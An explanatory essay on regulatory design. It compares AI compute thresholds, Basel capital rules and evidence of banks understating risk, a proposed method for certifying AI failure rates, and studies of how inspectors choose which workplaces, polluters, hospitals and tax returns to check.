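The EU covers a model that meets either of its conditions, compute or designation. California requires both high compute and high revenue for its heavier duties, which spares small companies but could leave out a powerful model from a company with little revenue so far. Which combination is better depends on how burdensome the duties are. Requiring a two-page notice to the regulator for 33 harmless models would do little harm, but requiring months of outside testing for all of them would do much more. A sensible law might therefore require notices at a low threshold and reserve testing for a much shorter list. In practice, the mistakes will also overlap more than assumed in the table, since a small model that falls below the compute threshold is often one that nobody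 has thought to test.

The EU could bring that small model under its rule by designating it, a power California lacks. But developers don't have to notify the Commission of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so it relies on the scientific panel, published test results and its own 36 evaluators to find them. A developer could also release a model for download before the Commission finished deciding, and designating it then would not recall the copies already downloaded.

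None of this would have helped much in New York, where the city did not know which employers had decided that the law didn't apply to them. The simplest fix there would be to require every employer above a certain size to state each year whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it claims to be outside the law, why. Some would give false answers, but investigators could check the answers and courts could punish false ones. The EU's register of exempted systems already does part of this, but lawmakers unfortunately removed the reasons from it.

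## Writing a risk estimate into the rule

A compute threshold imposes the same duties on a model just above it as on one a hundred times larger. Bank regulators have spent nearly forty years on more ambitious rules, whose requirements rise and fall with estimated risk. This is the largest attempt so far to tie legal requirements to measured risk, and researchers can check the estimates against actual outcomes because a borrower either defaults or doesn't.

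The rules govern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners. If a bank lends 100 million, using 8 million from shareholders and 92 million from depositors, it can lose 8 million before depositors lose anything. The bank lends out its capital along with the deposits rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. Governments insure deposits and tend to rescue large banks, so the owners don't bear the full cost of a failure. Without a legal minimum, they would often put in less than is safe.

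The minimum depends on a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier assets:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

### From fixed weights to banks' own models

Before 1988 each country set its own capital rules for banks. The Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* reports that some countries compared a bank's equity with its total assets, while others, including the United States, used a few risk weights. The first international agreement, Basel I, was 30 pages long and gave each type of asset one of a few fixed weights. Loans to companies had a weight of 100 percent and most home mortgages 50 percent. A bank therefore needed as much capital for a loan to a struggling manufacturer as for the same loan to a thriving one. The struggling firm would pay more interest, so a bank could raise its returns by picking riskier borrowers within a category.

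Basel II, which regulators agreed in 2004, let banks replace the fixed weights with estimates from their own models once a supervisor had approved the models. The main estimate is a borrower's probability of default within a year. Banks using the advanced version also estimate how much of each loan they would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula then sets the capital a bank needs to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years.

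A bank with 100 million of mortgages might estimate that 1 percent of borrowers default in an average year and that it loses 12 percent of the loan each time. Under the formula, about 11 percent would default in the very bad year. Interest payments should cover losses from the ordinary 1 percent, so capital has to cover losses on the other 10 million of defaulted loans. At 12 percent, the capital requirement is 1.2 million, equivalent to a risk weight of 15 percent. If the bank puts the probability of default at 0.5 percent instead, the requirement for the same mortgages falls to about 0.75 million.

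After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators kept the models but added two simpler backstops, as part of Basel III. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 percent of total assets, however safe they are. The output floor, which regulators agreed in 2017, stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. With Basel II's standard mortgage weight of 35 percent, the same 100 million of mortgages needs:

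| Requirement | Calculation | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight (Basel I) | 100 million × 50% × 8% | 4 million |
| Bank's own model (Basel II) | 100 million × 15% × 8% | 1.2 million |
| Output floor (Basel III) | 100 million × 72.5% × 35% × 8% | 2.03 million |
| Leverage ratio (Basel III) | 100 million × 3% | 3 million |

A bank has to meet every requirement in force, so under Basel III the leverage ratio would determine how much capital the bank needs here. This happens whenever the average risk weight is below 37.5 percent, because 8 percent of 37.5 percent is 3 percent. For company loans with a weight of 100 percent, the risk-based requirement is 8 million and the leverage ratio makes no difference.

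This table simplifies the floor, which in practice applies to a bank's total rather than to each portfolio. Suppose the bank also has 100 million of company loans, with a modelled weight of 90 percent and a standard weight of 100 percent. Its modelled total is 15 + 90 = 105 million, while the floor is 72.5 percent of (35 + 100) million, or 97.9 million. The floor then has no effect, and the bank can keep its 15 percent weight on the mortgages. The table also leaves out the extra buffers that banks must hold and the narrower definition of capital used in the leverage ratio.

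### What German banks predicted

Basel II depended on banks estimating risk honestly even though a lower estimate saved them money. Germany's introduction of the rules made it possible to test whether they did. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the model-based approach. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, over several years. While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank still had to report a probability of default for each borrower, but the figure did not yet affect its capital requirement.

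The same company often borrowed from two of these banks, one whose estimate already affected its capital and one whose estimate did not. Both were estimating the same thing, because a German company that defaults on one loan generally defaults on all of them. The researchers could therefore compare estimates for the same company in the same year, which removes most differences between borrowers. They also looked at averages across all the loans from 2008 to 2012:

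| | Estimate affected capital | Portfolio awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest to highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For the same company in the same year, risk predictions were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital requirements. Correcting an error of that size would raise the median loan's capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

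The recession can't explain this pattern, because predictions for the portfolios awaiting approval roughly matched or exceeded actual defaults in the same years. The approved models ranked borrowers by risk slightly better, but their predictions were too low overall. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have passed them.

The errors were also largest for the borrowers rated safest, where the formula makes required capital most sensitive to the estimated probability of default. Among the quarter of modelled loans with the lowest predictions, banks expected 0.06 percent to default, and 0.53 percent did. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have added 34.7 billion euros, or 76 percent, to the capital required for the unsecured part of the modelled loans. About 70 percent of that increase would have come from the quarter with the lowest predictions. Banks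 with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company.

The interest rates suggest that banks knew about the extra risk. Banks charged more on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same company in the same period. This evidence is weaker than the default figures, because the researchers had to reconstruct the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly loan observations. Interest also depends on competition and the terms of the loan. Still, if the banks had mistaken these borrowers for safe ones, they should have charged them less.

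The researchers say their paper is not about outright fraud, and a bank can know about a risk without falsifying its model. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The underestimation was worse for loans granted in the year after the reform than in the year before. One plausible explanation is that loan officers used unfavourable information when setting the interest rate but left it out of the model. If an officer heard that a company was about to lose its biggest customer and left that out, a supervisor reading the file would not know that anything was missing.

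More recent figures look better. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) uses reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, collected between 2017 and 2024. For loans to small and medium-sized companies, predicted defaults averaged 1.5 times actual ones. But the ratio varied widely between banks, and one bank's excess caution doesn't cover another's losses. The ratio was about 1.7 at the median bank but about 0.5 at the tenth percentile, where twice as many borrowers defaulted as the bank had predicted.

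A single bad year does not prove that an estimate is wrong. A bank that predicts a 1 percent default rate for 1,000 borrowers expects 10 defaults. If defaults were independent, 16 or more would occur only about one year in twenty, so a simple statistical test would flag the estimate. But recessions hit many companies together, so 16 defaults may just reflect a bad year. The simple test flags estimates as too low for 16.7 percent of lending, while a version that allows for linked defaults flags about 3 percent. Correcting the estimates would lower the banks' combined capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

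That is reassuring about the average EU bank in those years, and Casellina and colleagues credit better data and more cautious estimates for the improvement. It doesn't overturn the German result, because the period and the borrowers differ, and supervisors had spent years repairing the models. Those years also didn't include a long recession like the one after 2008. According to the EBA (2026), banks' default estimates varied less by 2024 than in 2015 for several types of lending, but differences in actual default rates still explained only part of the remaining variation.

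### Whether a cruder ratio works better

Even a bank that doesn't want to understate its risks has to estimate them from limited data. Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, that this was reason enough to prefer simpler rules. They looked at about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention.

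Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of banks that later failed did not differ significantly from those of banks that survived. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without weighting them for risk, was significantly lower at the banks that failed, by 1.2 percentage points on average. The most elaborate measure of risk was therefore less useful than this simple ratio, at least for the large, complex banks it was meant for.

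The result reversed among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. For these banks, the risk-weighted ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure at the usual levels, while the leverage ratio was not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Smaller banks' risks may be easier to measure. Or American banks, which already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, may have bought riskier assets to earn more within it, which would have made the leverage ratio less informative.

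The second explanation matters for the large banks too. A ratio that predicted failure when many of them had no legal reason to manage it could become a worse predictor once regulators enforced it. The large-bank result also comes from a single crisis. It is good evidence that the old risk weights performed badly, but weaker evidence about how a leverage ratio would perform as the main rule.

Their broader argument is about over-fitting. A model with many adjustable numbers can match past data very closely, but some of what it matches is chance and won't recur. A large bank's models could contain millions of such numbers, while its loan data might cover only 20 to 30 years, barely one full cycle of boom and crisis. With so little data, a simple formula may predict the future more accurately than a complex model, even though it misses real differences between loans.

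To show this, they generated artificial share prices from a known mathematical process and compared models that forecast how much the prices would vary. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple model did better than one with the same structure as the process itself, because the more complex model had more parameters and small samples gave poor estimates of them. The model with the correct structure needed more than 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to beat a much simpler one.

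They found something similar with the smaller American banks. A model using five indicators of a bank's health fitted past failures well. But when they built it from a random sample of 100 banks and used it to predict failures at other banks, it did worse than each indicator alone. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single indicator based on how much cash, government debt and other easily sold assets a bank held. This supports using fewer indicators, though it doesn't show that the leverage ratio is the one to keep. No capital ratio measures how fast depositors might leave, and a run by depositors brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

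Over-fitting alone doesn't explain the German results, because honest errors should not be largest where they save a bank the most capital. Longer records would reduce over-fitting but wouldn't be a full remedy, because a bank with 200 years of data would still gain from a low estimate.

### Why regulators use both

If the leverage ratio were the only rule, 3 million of capital would support 100 million of government bonds or 100 million of risky company loans. The loans pay more, so the bank would have an incentive to choose them. Risk weights counter that incentive, while the leverage ratio limits how much a bank can gain from underestimating its risks. Haldane and Madouros accept this and suggest giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio more equal standing. They also consider a 3 percent minimum leverage ratio too low. In their data, a minimum of about 4 percent would have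 best separated the banks that failed from those that survived, and guarding the largest banks against failure would have required more than 7 percent.

The EU is phasing in the output floor, which began at 50 percent in January 2025, is 55 percent in 2026 and will reach 72.5 percent in 2030. At 55 percent, the floor on the example mortgages is 1.54 million, instead of 2.03 million at 72.5 percent. EU law also lets national governments allow a standard weight of 10 percent, until the end of 2032, on the safest part of mortgages with a record of low losses. For mortgages that qualified in full, even a 72.5 percent floor would be only 0.58 million, less than half of what the bank's own model requires. The floor can't protect against an optimistic model if the standard weights used to calculate it are just as low.

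The United States has had a stricter floor. Under the Collins amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank using models must hold at least 100 percent of the capital that the standard approach requires. American regulators adopted a 50 percent weight for sound first mortgages in 2013, so the bank in the example needs 4 million, the same as under Basel I. In 2023, regulators proposed removing banks' own credit-risk models from the capital rules. Banks strongly opposed the plan, and in 2024 regulators said they would revise it.

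Regulators have since loosened the other backstop, the leverage requirement. From April 2026 the requirement for the parent companies of the largest American banks fell from 5 percent to 3 percent plus half of an existing surcharge for systemic importance, which makes 4 percent for a bank with a 2 percent surcharge. Regulators argued that the old level discouraged banks from holding and trading US government bonds, which are very safe but count in full towards the leverage ratio. The old level did have that effect, but lowering it also makes capital requirements depend more on the risk weights.

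Simplification has wide support, but people mean different things by it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler frameworks such as leverage ratios, combined with strong capital requirements. AFME, the large banks' lobby group, wants fewer overlapping documents without losing sensitivity to risk (*Response to EBA discussion paper on simplifying the credit risk framework*, 2026). A shorter rulebook that kept the banks' discretion over their estimates would do little about the problem in the German data.

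### Certifying an AI system's failure rate

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose adding one. A regulator would first set the highest acceptable rate and the conditions in which it applies. For a car's emergency braking system, these might include glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the camera. This would let a public body decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas California's SB 53 leaves each AI company to set its own limit.

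To test the system, a developer or an outside laboratory would then take a picture in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, make many slightly altered copies, and record the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a standard formula gives the chance that the system would choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is below the regulator's limit. Since the tester needs only the system's outputs, a second laboratory can repeat the test without knowing how the system works.

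The result depends heavily on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails at 0.50. A score that high is six standard deviations above the average, which on a normal curve happens about once in a billion times. A sample of 1,000 altered pictures would almost certainly contain no score near 0.50. The tester can check that the scores look normal where there are plenty of them, but has to assume that the curve keeps its shape all the way out to 0.50.

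Language models often fail even the first check. Levy and Perl report that when the alterations imitate typing errors, the scores frequently don't follow a normal distribution, even after a mathematical adjustment. The method can still be quite accurate in such cases. In one comparison, it estimated that a model would withstand 94.44 percent of alterations, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 percent. That is close enough to be useful for a system that fails one time in twenty, but not for one that fails one time in a billion, because the gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that failure rate.

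The margin for sampling error is a second obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a mathematical result that limits how far an average from a random sample is likely to be from the true one. For 99 percent confidence that the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by no more than a margin *t*, the number of pictures needed is:

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²) ≈ 2.3 / *t*²

A margin of one in a thousand takes 2.3 million pictures, which is feasible. The braking example borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If the tester treats that as a rate per picture, the test needs 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. A rate per hour is stricter still, because a camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, although one missed picture need not cause a crash. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept,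 without results from a real braking system, and acknowledge that this kind of margin is very conservative. Their method is much more practical for the looser limits that might suit an ordinary office tool.

The sample also has to match the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose a braking system misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 pictures with glare and 1 in a million without it. The overall failure rate is about 2 in a million where glare affects 1 percent of driving, and about 11 in a million where it affects 10 percent. With a limit of 5 in a million, the same software passes in the first location and fails in the second. Levy and Perl accept that a certificate no longer holds once conditions move outside those tested, but somebody would have to notice the change.

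The developer is likely to have the best records of how often glare occurs and the largest stock of pictures, so it has much the same opportunity as the German banks. It could pass by choosing mild examples of glare or a low estimate of its frequency, without falsifying any tests. A regulator could reduce this risk by collecting its own pictures and comparing certified rates with failures on the road, as bank supervisors compare predictions with defaults. It could also borrow the idea of a backstop and require a second, independent sensor however low the certified failure rate.

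Comparing estimates with real failures works only if there are enough failures to count. It can't confirm a rate of one in a billion within a useful time, and it helps little with the rare catastrophes that most concern regulators of frontier AI. The method also deliberately excludes attacks, because it treats failures as random accidents. Someone trying to get dangerous instructions from a chatbot will keep rewording the request. If each wording had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, a person who tried 1,000 wordings would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

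## Choosing whom to inspect

A regulator can check only a small share of the firms its rules cover, so its choice of which firms to inspect can matter as much as the wording of the rules. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and state agencies are responsible for millions of workplaces, but inspectors visit less than 1 percent of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024).

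### Five ways to choose

The simplest method is to visit every site at a fixed interval. This covers every site and gives none grounds to complain of being singled out, but it requires many visits. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, was responsible for 49,528 locations when Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Intelligent Monitoring?*. In a letter to Parliament, CQC (2026) reported publishing 5,401 assessments between April 2025 and mid-February 2026, or about 6,100 a year. If the number of locations is still similar, one round at that pace would take about eight years. The law firm Bevan Brittan, in *CQC better regulation consultation inspection frequency reports and provider relationships*, quotes a proposal for a cycle of three to five years, which would require roughly 10,000 to 16,500 visits a year.

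A random draw gives every site the same chance of a visit. It prevents favouritism and shows how common violations are, but many visits go to sites with nothing wrong.

Complaints come from people who know the site, such as workers and neighbours. But complaints are a poor guide to whom to inspect when the danger is invisible or complaining is difficult. New York City, for example, received only two complaints about hiring software in about two years.

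An agency can also let its officials choose whom to inspect. An experienced official may know which factory runs its filters only in daylight, which no database will contain. The same freedom lets an official spare a friend or keep returning to familiar places.

Finally, an agency can combine its records into a statistical score and visit the sites that score worst. This method treats similar sites alike and costs little to run, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the records.

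Most agencies use a mixture of methods to choose whom to inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, 35 percent of pollution inspections were routine, 30 percent followed an application for a new or renewed licence, and 24 percent checked on an earlier violation or a promised repair. Public complaints and miscellaneous reasons accounted for the rest. English health regulators have changed their mixture repeatedly. *Accounting for failure* describes a move from rolling reviews by seconded NHS staff to a professional inspectorate, which made regular visits and added unannounced ones when it received worrying information.

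### The most dangerous site may be the wrong one

It seems obvious that inspectors should go where the danger is greatest. But a visit is useful only if something changes afterwards, so an agency that wants to prevent the most harm needs to consider how a site will respond:

harm prevented by a visit = expected harm without the visit × share of it that the visit removes

Suppose a large steelworks is expected to have 40 injuries over the next few years. Its managers have already fixed most of what an inspector could find, so an inspection would cut injuries by 2 percent, preventing 0.8. A furniture factory is expected to have only 15 injuries, but its managers have never thought about guards on the saws, so an inspection would cut injuries by 10 percent, preventing 1.5. Inspecting the furniture factory would prevent nearly twice as many injuries, even though fewer than half as many are expected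 there.

An agency can estimate the first number from past records. The second is much harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same factory both with and without an inspection. Two large studies used random assignment to address this problem.

### Gujarat's officials against a random draw

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can order a plant to install equipment or close. They randomly assigned half of 960 plants in highly polluting industries to receive extra inspections between 2009 and 2011.

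New teams of two, a scientist recently retired from the board and a serving engineer, made the extra visits. Every morning they received a random list of plants. The board's ordinary inspections continued in both groups. According to the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the officials who decided how to respond to each report did not know which group the plant belonged to.

The extra visits raised the inspection rate from 1.40 to 3.24 a year, according to the 2014 draft of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. At the end of the study, independent teams, mainly from university engineering departments, measured emissions at the plants. Without extra visits, 61 percent of readings were within the legal limit. Extra visits raised this by 3.6 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9 percent of the time. Average pollution did not fall significantly,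 because most of the improvement came from plants that had been only slightly over the limit. The board also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their obligations, which had no significant effect.

In the first year, the board found about twice as many plants over the limit in the group with extra visits as in the other group. But it found almost the same number of extreme polluters, with readings more than five times the limit at 35 plants in the first group and 33 in the second. The officials seem to have already known where most of the worst plants were. When they chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The board also kept its severe penalties mainly for extreme polluters, so a visit to a moderately dirty plant often led to nothing worse than a letter.

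Because the experiment changed both the number of visits and who chose them, Duflo and colleagues needed a model to separate the two effects. In their model, officials receive an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and send inspectors where they expect the largest reduction. After fitting the model to the experiment, they simulated the same number of visits assigned either by officials or at random. In the simulations, the visits officials chose cut pollution three times as much.

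That figure comes from a simulation that assumes officials were trying to reduce pollution. The counts of extreme polluters support the same conclusion without that assumption. Still, this evidence covers only one state's officials, and the 2014 draft cites research in which bureaucrats and politicians elsewhere misused the same freedom.

Duflo and colleagues conclude that Gujarat's pollution board had poor information about how much plants polluted, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions. Private auditors might have supplied that information, but they had a conflict of interest and wrote inaccurate reports. Officials still chose which plants to inspect much better than a random draw would have, mostly because a random draw uses no information.

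### Prediction in American workplaces

OSHA had much better records. Under a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014, it used an annual survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries to list the ones with the highest injury rates. About 3,500 went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. Local offices often lacked the staff to inspect every workplace on a list, so they entered the number of inspections they could manage and OSHA's software picked that many at random.

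The agency had therefore been running a large experiment for years, mainly because it was short of inspectors. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare workplaces that the software had picked with those it had passed over. They estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep somebody off work) over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

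Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, is more cautious in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. It puts the effect at 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years and calls the evidence "highly suggestive but not yet strong". Its figure is lower mainly because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces it had first passed over. By the fourth year after the draw, OSHA had inspected 78 percent of the workplaces picked and 28 percent of the others under the programme, so comparing the two groups directly understates the effect of an inspection. In one such comparison, the picked workplaces had 0.178 fewer serious injuries a year, or 0.89 over five years. Dividing that by the 50-point gap in inspection rates gives about 1.8 per inspection, and Johnson and colleagues' own adjustment gives 2.4.

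The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but it is scaled up from a difference of only 3 or 4 percent between the two groups, so its exact value is uncertain. Even the lower figure would justify the inspections. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the cost of a serious injury to society at about $53,500. Preventing 0.8 injuries is therefore worth about $43,000, before subtracting what the firm spends on repairs.

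The researchers next asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors to different workplaces on its lists. One machine-learning model predicted how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another estimated how many an inspection would prevent. Both used records such as past injuries, size, industry, earlier inspections and how promptly the firm paid its bills. They built the models on half of the randomised workplaces, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

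If OSHA had inspected the workplaces where the models predicted the largest reductions in injuries, it would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as its actual choices did. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, without considering how they would respond to an inspection, would have prevented nearly as many. Either method could have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

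If an inspection cuts injuries by roughly the same percentage everywhere, the site with the most expected injuries is also the site where a visit prevents the most. Reversals like the steelworks and the furniture factory can happen, but the near-tie means that either they were uncommon on OSHA's lists or the model could not identify them reliably. For an agency considering such a system, predicted injuries are also much easier to check than the predicted effect of a visit. The predictions explained about 70 percent of the variation in later injuries at workplaces that OSHA did not inspect, and no such test exists for the predicted effect of a visit.

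The gain holds even when the models use only data that OSHA would have had at the time. When the researchers tested the models on the 2007–2010 lists, the workplaces with the most predicted injuries had 0.8 to 1.0 fewer serious injuries a year if OSHA had picked them for inspection. For those with the largest predicted reductions, the figure was 0.6 to 0.7. Both ranges also include results from models built on all ten years of data. The estimates are too imprecise to say which method is better, so most agencies would do well to start with the simpler one.

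There was so much to gain because OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rates that were two years old and partly reflected bad luck, and because it used injuries per worker, while the models used the number of injuries. A foundry with 60 workers and 12 injuries per 100 workers has about 7 a year, and a warehouse with 1,000 workers and 5 per 100 has 50. If an inspection cuts injuries by 9 percent, it prevents 0.6 a year at the foundry and 4.5 at the warehouse. But each foundry worker is in more than twice as much danger, and an agency that counted only injuries prevented would rarely go there. Johnson and colleagues limited this problem by choosing only among workplaces that already had high rates. Modeling can't settle how much weight to give the foundry, because that is a question of fairness.

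### How the two studies fit together

The results look inconsistent at first. In Gujarat, random visits achieved little and officials chose well whom to inspect. In the United States, random visits prevented injuries, but OSHA's method of choosing whom to inspect fell well short of what was possible.

Part of the explanation is that OSHA drew at random only from workplaces it had already singled out. For every 100 workers, those on its primary list averaged 12.8 injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. Those on the secondary list averaged 7.0, and the average for all private workplaces was 2.3. The Gujarat plants were in polluting industries but had not been selected for their own measured emissions. The consequences of an inspection also differed, since a violation found by an American inspector typically leads to a fine, whereas a Gujarat plant moderately over the limit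 could expect a warning.

Duflo and colleagues compared officials' judgement with chance, while Johnson and colleagues compared a ranking by past injury rates with a model's predictions. Neither study compared officials with a model, so neither shows which chooses better. Together they suggest that the answer depends on the agency's records. OSHA had yearly injury counts from tens of thousands of workplaces, enough to build a useful model. The Gujarat board had few reliable readings, so a model would have had less information to work with than the officials did. An agency with such sparse records should probably let its officials choose while it spends money on measurement.

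Both studies suggest that where inspectors go matters at least as much as how many there are. Gujarat more than doubled its visits for a small gain. OSHA could have gained a great deal by making the same number of visits to different workplaces.

### A hospital score that did not work

OSHA's records measured the harm it wanted to prevent. English hospitals had more data, but less of it measured harm directly. From 2013, CQC used a tool called Intelligent Monitoring to rate the risk at each NHS trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The tool drew on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistleblower reports and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. CQC then placed each trust in one of six bands, based on its total score as a percentage of the worst possible total.

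A trust with 150 indicators, of which 15 showed risk and 3 showed elevated risk, would score 21 out of a possible 300, or 7 percent, just enough for the highest-risk band. Every indicator counted equally, so an elevated risk on flu vaccination added as much as an elevated risk on deaths.

Griffiths and colleagues could test the tool because CQC had promised to inspect every trust whatever its score. They compared the score before each of 103 inspections with the rating that followed, and counted a trust as performing poorly if inspectors rated it "requires improvement" or "inadequate".

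| Score before the visit | Inspections | Performing poorly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 53 | 43 | 81% |

Trusts with low-risk scores were, if anything, slightly more likely to perform poorly. By the measure CQC used, the score was right 48 percent of the time. Four in five inspections ended in a poor rating and the score put about half the trusts in the low-risk group, so random labels in the same proportions would have been right about 49 percent of the time.

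The score was slightly better at identifying the worst trusts. Of the 27 inspections in the highest-risk band, 6 found inadequate care, compared with about 3.4 expected from a random 27. But this result came from the most favourable of several dividing lines the researchers tried, and 7 of the 13 inadequate trusts still fell outside the highest-risk band.

The study could not establish why the score failed. Equal weighting may have obscured the useful indicators, but critics said CQC's previous tool, which used hundreds of weighted indicators, could not predict problems either. Most of the data described whole trusts, which could hide one bad ward. CQC may also have inspected some apparently safe trusts early because it had heard something worrying, which would make the score look worse than it was.

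Alternatively, the inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, in which case no score could have predicted them. This possibility will remain important because CQC says in *Our initial response to our public consultation* that it will stop using numerical scoring to reach its ratings and rely on inspectors' structured professional judgement. Any future targeting tool will then have to predict those judgements.

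Patients' online feedback, a much simpler source of information, did predict inspectors' ratings. Griffiths and Leaver (2017), in *Wisdom of patients*, averaged the star ratings that patients had left on an NHS website and Facebook in the 90 days before an inspection, along with tweets converted to stars. Inspectors gave poor ratings to 70 of the 80 hospitals with the lowest averages, or 87.5 percent, compared with 72 percent for hospitals chosen at random. The lowest 80 also included 14 of the 30 hospitals rated inadequate, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

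This is a real but modest improvement, and it may not extend to hidden dangers. Inspectors also rate whether a hospital is caring and responsive, which patients can see for themselves. Patients notice a long wait much more easily than a badly sterilised instrument, and only 13 of the 518 tweets about quality of care that the researchers classified by hand concerned safety.

### Scores that learn only from past inspections

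CQC learned that its score wasn't working only because it also visited apparently safe trusts. If it had visited only the 50 cases the score rated high-risk, it would have found poor care in 78 percent of them and could easily have concluded that the score worked.

The same problem affects any score built from an agency's own inspection results, because the agency has no results from places it did not visit. Suppose a city has 1,000 warehouses and inspects 20 of them, all after complaints, and finds violations in 12. Of the 980 uninspected warehouses, 49 also have violations. A model trained on the inspection results would put the risk for a typical warehouse at 60 percent, when the true figure is 61 in 1,000, or about 6 percent. Because of that overestimate, the agency would send its inspectors to warehouses for the next year.

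Underestimates of risk last longer than overestimates, which are corrected when inspectors visit and find nothing wrong. If inspectors have never visited small workshops, the records contain no violations by small workshops. A model that treats the lack of recorded violations as evidence of compliance will keep sending inspectors elsewhere, so the underestimate is never corrected.

Johnson and colleagues largely avoided this problem because workplaces reported their injuries whether or not OSHA inspected them. But the Center for Progressive Reform argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully. It also misses firms that under-report injuries or expose workers to hazards that have not yet hurt anyone, such as a badly corroded pressure vessel at a refinery with very few minor injuries.

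Johnson and colleagues found no cluster of workplaces reporting injury rates just below the cutoff for the inspection list. Such a cluster would have been a sign of manipulation. But OSHA changed the cutoff in most years and based it on injuries from two years earlier, so firms would have had trouble aiming just below it. A fixed, published cutoff would be much easier to stay under.

### Unequal audits

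A score can also distribute visits unfairly without anyone intending it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects tax returns for audit without knowing the taxpayer's race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn and colleagues (2023) inferred race statistically from names and addresses, and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the difference arose because, among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others.

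The researchers tested whether the pursuit of unpaid tax explained the disparity by simulating other ways of selecting returns, using IRS audits of a random sample of taxpayers. Selecting the returns with the most underreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The disparity grew when the simulation selected returns to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, or to avoid audits that found nothing.

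If the IRS selects audits to avoid fruitless ones, it favors returns that are likely to contain an error, regardless of the error's size. Suppose one return has a 60 percent chance of a $2,000 error and another has a 20 percent chance of a $20,000 error. An audit of the first is three times as likely to find an error, but it recovers $1,200 on average, compared with $4,000 for the second. The IRS can check a simple credit claim cheaply by mail, which narrows the gap once costs are counted. But cost alone wouldn't explain unequal audit rates among people claiming the same credit.

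A workplace regulator would make the same mistake if it judged its inspectors by how often they find violations. Missing paperwork is easy to find nearly everywhere, so a high rate may show only that inspectors look for minor violations.

### Sites that nobody visits

Even accurate risk scores will rank many sites as low-risk. Black and Baldwin (2012) warn in *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* that regulators who concentrate on high risks can neglect low ones that add up or grow. Suppose 1,000 high-risk sites each have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and 9,000 low-risk sites each have a 1 percent chance. The high-risk sites would have about 50 serious accidents a year, and the low-risk sites about 90.

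If a visit removes a tenth of the danger anywhere, it still removes five times as much danger at a high-risk site, so inspectors shouldn't spend most of their time at low-risk ones. But the agency needs some cheaper way to reach the other 9,000 sites, such as simple equipment standards or checks by insurers. Letters may not be enough, judging by the one in Gujarat.

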